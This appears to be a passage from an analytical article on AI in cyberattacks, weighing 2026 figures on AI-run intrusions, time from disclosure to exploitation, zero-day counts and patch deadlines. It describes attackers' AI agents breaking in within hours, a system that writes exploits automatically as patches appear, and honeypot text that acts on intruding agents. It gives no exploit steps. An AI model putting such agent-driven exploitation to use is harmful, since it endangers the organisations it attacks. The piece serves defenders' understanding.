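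Breach data probably undercount AI-run intrusions, but news coverage makes them seem more common than they are. An ordinary break-in with a stolen password seldom makes the news, while Check Point's report, Microsoft's and the *International AI Safety Report* all mention the same espionage campaign, which Anthropic reported.

Whether AI-run attacks are "rare" or "common" also depends on whether one counts attackers or victims. The attacker in the PaperCut campaign took login details from 280 servers. If Verizon counted each of those as a breach, that one attacker would add more than 1% to its total for the year. AI-run attacks could therefore account for a noticeable share of victims but a tiny share of attackers, as one would expect of a technology that lets one person attack many organisations at a time.

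Honeypots could help measure how many intruders are AI agents. The text that JADEPUFFER's agent read and acted on would work as a test on every intruder, not just the suspicious ones. The results would cover only attackers who target honeypots, and a careful person could still pass for an agent. But repeating the test over several years would at least show a trend.

### From disclosure to exploitation

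Once a vendor announces a vulnerability, defenders have to patch it before attackers exploit it. The second claim about speed is that AI has cut the time they have to do this from days to hours. Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) describes a larger drop, "from months to mere hours". It also notes that the underlying data are from 2025, before the latest models.

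Companies start and stop the clock at different points.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Release of the patch | Exploitation | −7 days on average |
| Microsoft | Disclosure | Exploitation | "Single-digit days" |
| Microsoft | Discovery "in the wild" | Weaponisation | Median under 24 hours |
| CrowdStrike, relayed by ThaiCERT | Discovery | Weaponisation with AI | Within 48 hours for 88% |

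Mandiant's negative figure means that, on average, attackers exploited a flaw a week before its patch came out. This average can mislead because a single zero-day used secretly for months lowers it sharply. If attackers exploited nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the average would be −7 days, even though defenders had three days to patch nine of the ten flaws. Kutscher connects the fall to the growing use of zero-days, not to AI. Verizon's study has a figure that is easier to understand. According to jcmunera, attackers had used 29% of the flaws that joined the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 before anyone disclosed them.

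For the other 71%, the time between disclosure and exploitation matters, and it seems to be short. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, which keeps the list, added more than 110 vulnerabilities between November 2025 and May 2026, most of them within a week of disclosure. But the list contains only flaws that attackers are known to have used, so it can't show how soon they will exploit a typical flaw, or whether they ever will.

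"Weaponisation" is a weaker measure because it requires only that an exploit exists, and AI makes it easy to produce exploits that don't work. Most of the hundreds of supposed exploits that followed October's two PHP patches didn't work, but an analyst who measured the time to the first published exploit would still have recorded a very fast weaponisation. Microsoft's starting point is also puzzling, since security companies usually say that a flaw is "in the wild" when attackers are already exploiting it.

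CrowdStrike's 88% can't refer to all vulnerabilities, although ThaiCERT's wording suggests that it does. Microsoft's report gives a forecast of about 72,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026, 88% of which would be more than 63,000. VulnCheck, a security company that tracks exploitation, found that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). CrowdStrike's figure presumably covers a much smaller group of flaws that attackers were already interested in.

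The percentage of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has hardly changed, according to VulnCheck, but the total has grown sharply. By mid-November, the number recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. If attackers still exploit 1.4% of vulnerabilities, they now exploit roughly 1,400 instead of 700. If AI had found only obscure flaws that no attacker wanted, the percentage should have fallen by about half.

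None of these time measurements isolates what AI contributes. The PaperCut campaign comes closer because GreyNoise could see the attacker's side. The agents went from an empty workspace to a break-in in under four hours, but the attacker had chosen to wait four days after the patch before starting. AI shortened the part that used to need an expert. A system like exploit_agent, which starts on each patch by itself, would also remove the four-day wait.

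### Zero-days

Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from a monthly average of eight in 2025 and 11 earlier in 2026. Of all the figures, this is the clearest sign of a change in the middle of the year, some months after the first models that were very good at finding vulnerabilities appeared. But one month doesn't establish a trend, and one group can use several zero-days in the same campaign. The count also includes only the zero-days that somebody caught, so it would rise if defenders, who also have AI, got better at catching them.

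The count also doesn't show how many of the 22 were found by attackers using AI. In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it against many organisations at once. It got past the second login check in a popular administration tool, but only for someone who already had a valid password. Google alerted the vendor and may have prevented the attack.

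Google has "high confidence" that a model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, but doesn't think it was Google's own model, Gemini. The exploit read like a textbook, with many instructive comments, and included a severity score that the model had apparently made up. These are good reasons to think that AI wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a chatbot for the code. Google also argues that the kind of flaw points to AI. The developer had built a mistaken assumption into the software's logic, and language models are better at noticing such mistakes than the usual scanning tools. Human reviewers notice them too, so this supports Google's conclusion without proving it.

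The same edition suggests that known flaws may matter as much. The hacking group APT45 sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Google considers the resulting collection too large to manage in practice without AI. An attacker with such a collection doesn't need a zero-day if many organisations are slow to patch.

### Patch deadlines

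Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43, while the time defenders have to patch fell. The median organisation had 50% more of these flaws to deal with, which probably explains much of the delay.

Governments have responded with shorter deadlines. In the United States, Binding Operational Directive 26-04 allows three days for certain flaws. Such directives apply to federal civilian agencies, not private companies. CERT-In, India's computer emergency team, gives a figure of 12 hours. Check Point's report calls this advice, but some coverage calls it a mandate. The difference matters to an Indian company that needs a week to test a patch. Verizon's median of 43 days is about 14 times the American deadline and 86 times the Indian figure.

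These deadlines show how seriously officials take the threat, but they don't prove that attackers now need only hours, because they are a response to the threat and not a measurement of it. They also can't help with flaws that attackers use before a patch exists. CrowdStrike recommends patching within 24 to 48 hours, according to ThaiCERT. If only about one vulnerability in 70 is ever exploited, an organisation that tried to patch every vulnerability that quickly would spend most of its effort on flaws that no attacker will use. It makes more sense to set a short deadline only for the flaws that attackers are likely to exploit, provided someone can identify them early.

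According to jcmunera, Verizon's researchers found that attackers become less likely to return to a vulnerability on CISA's list as time passes since they last used it. The likelihood roughly halves by 30 days, halves again by 90 days and again by about nine months. After a year, it is about the same as for a flaw nobody has ever exploited. This favours fixing the most recently attacked flaws first, even if older ones have been waiting longer.

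PaperCut released its patches on 27 August, and attackers were exploiting the flaw by the next day. An organisation that met a three-day deadline would still have been exposed to those early attackers, but it would have finished patching before the attacker GreyNoise followed had begun. One that took 43 days would have been open to attack until 9 October.
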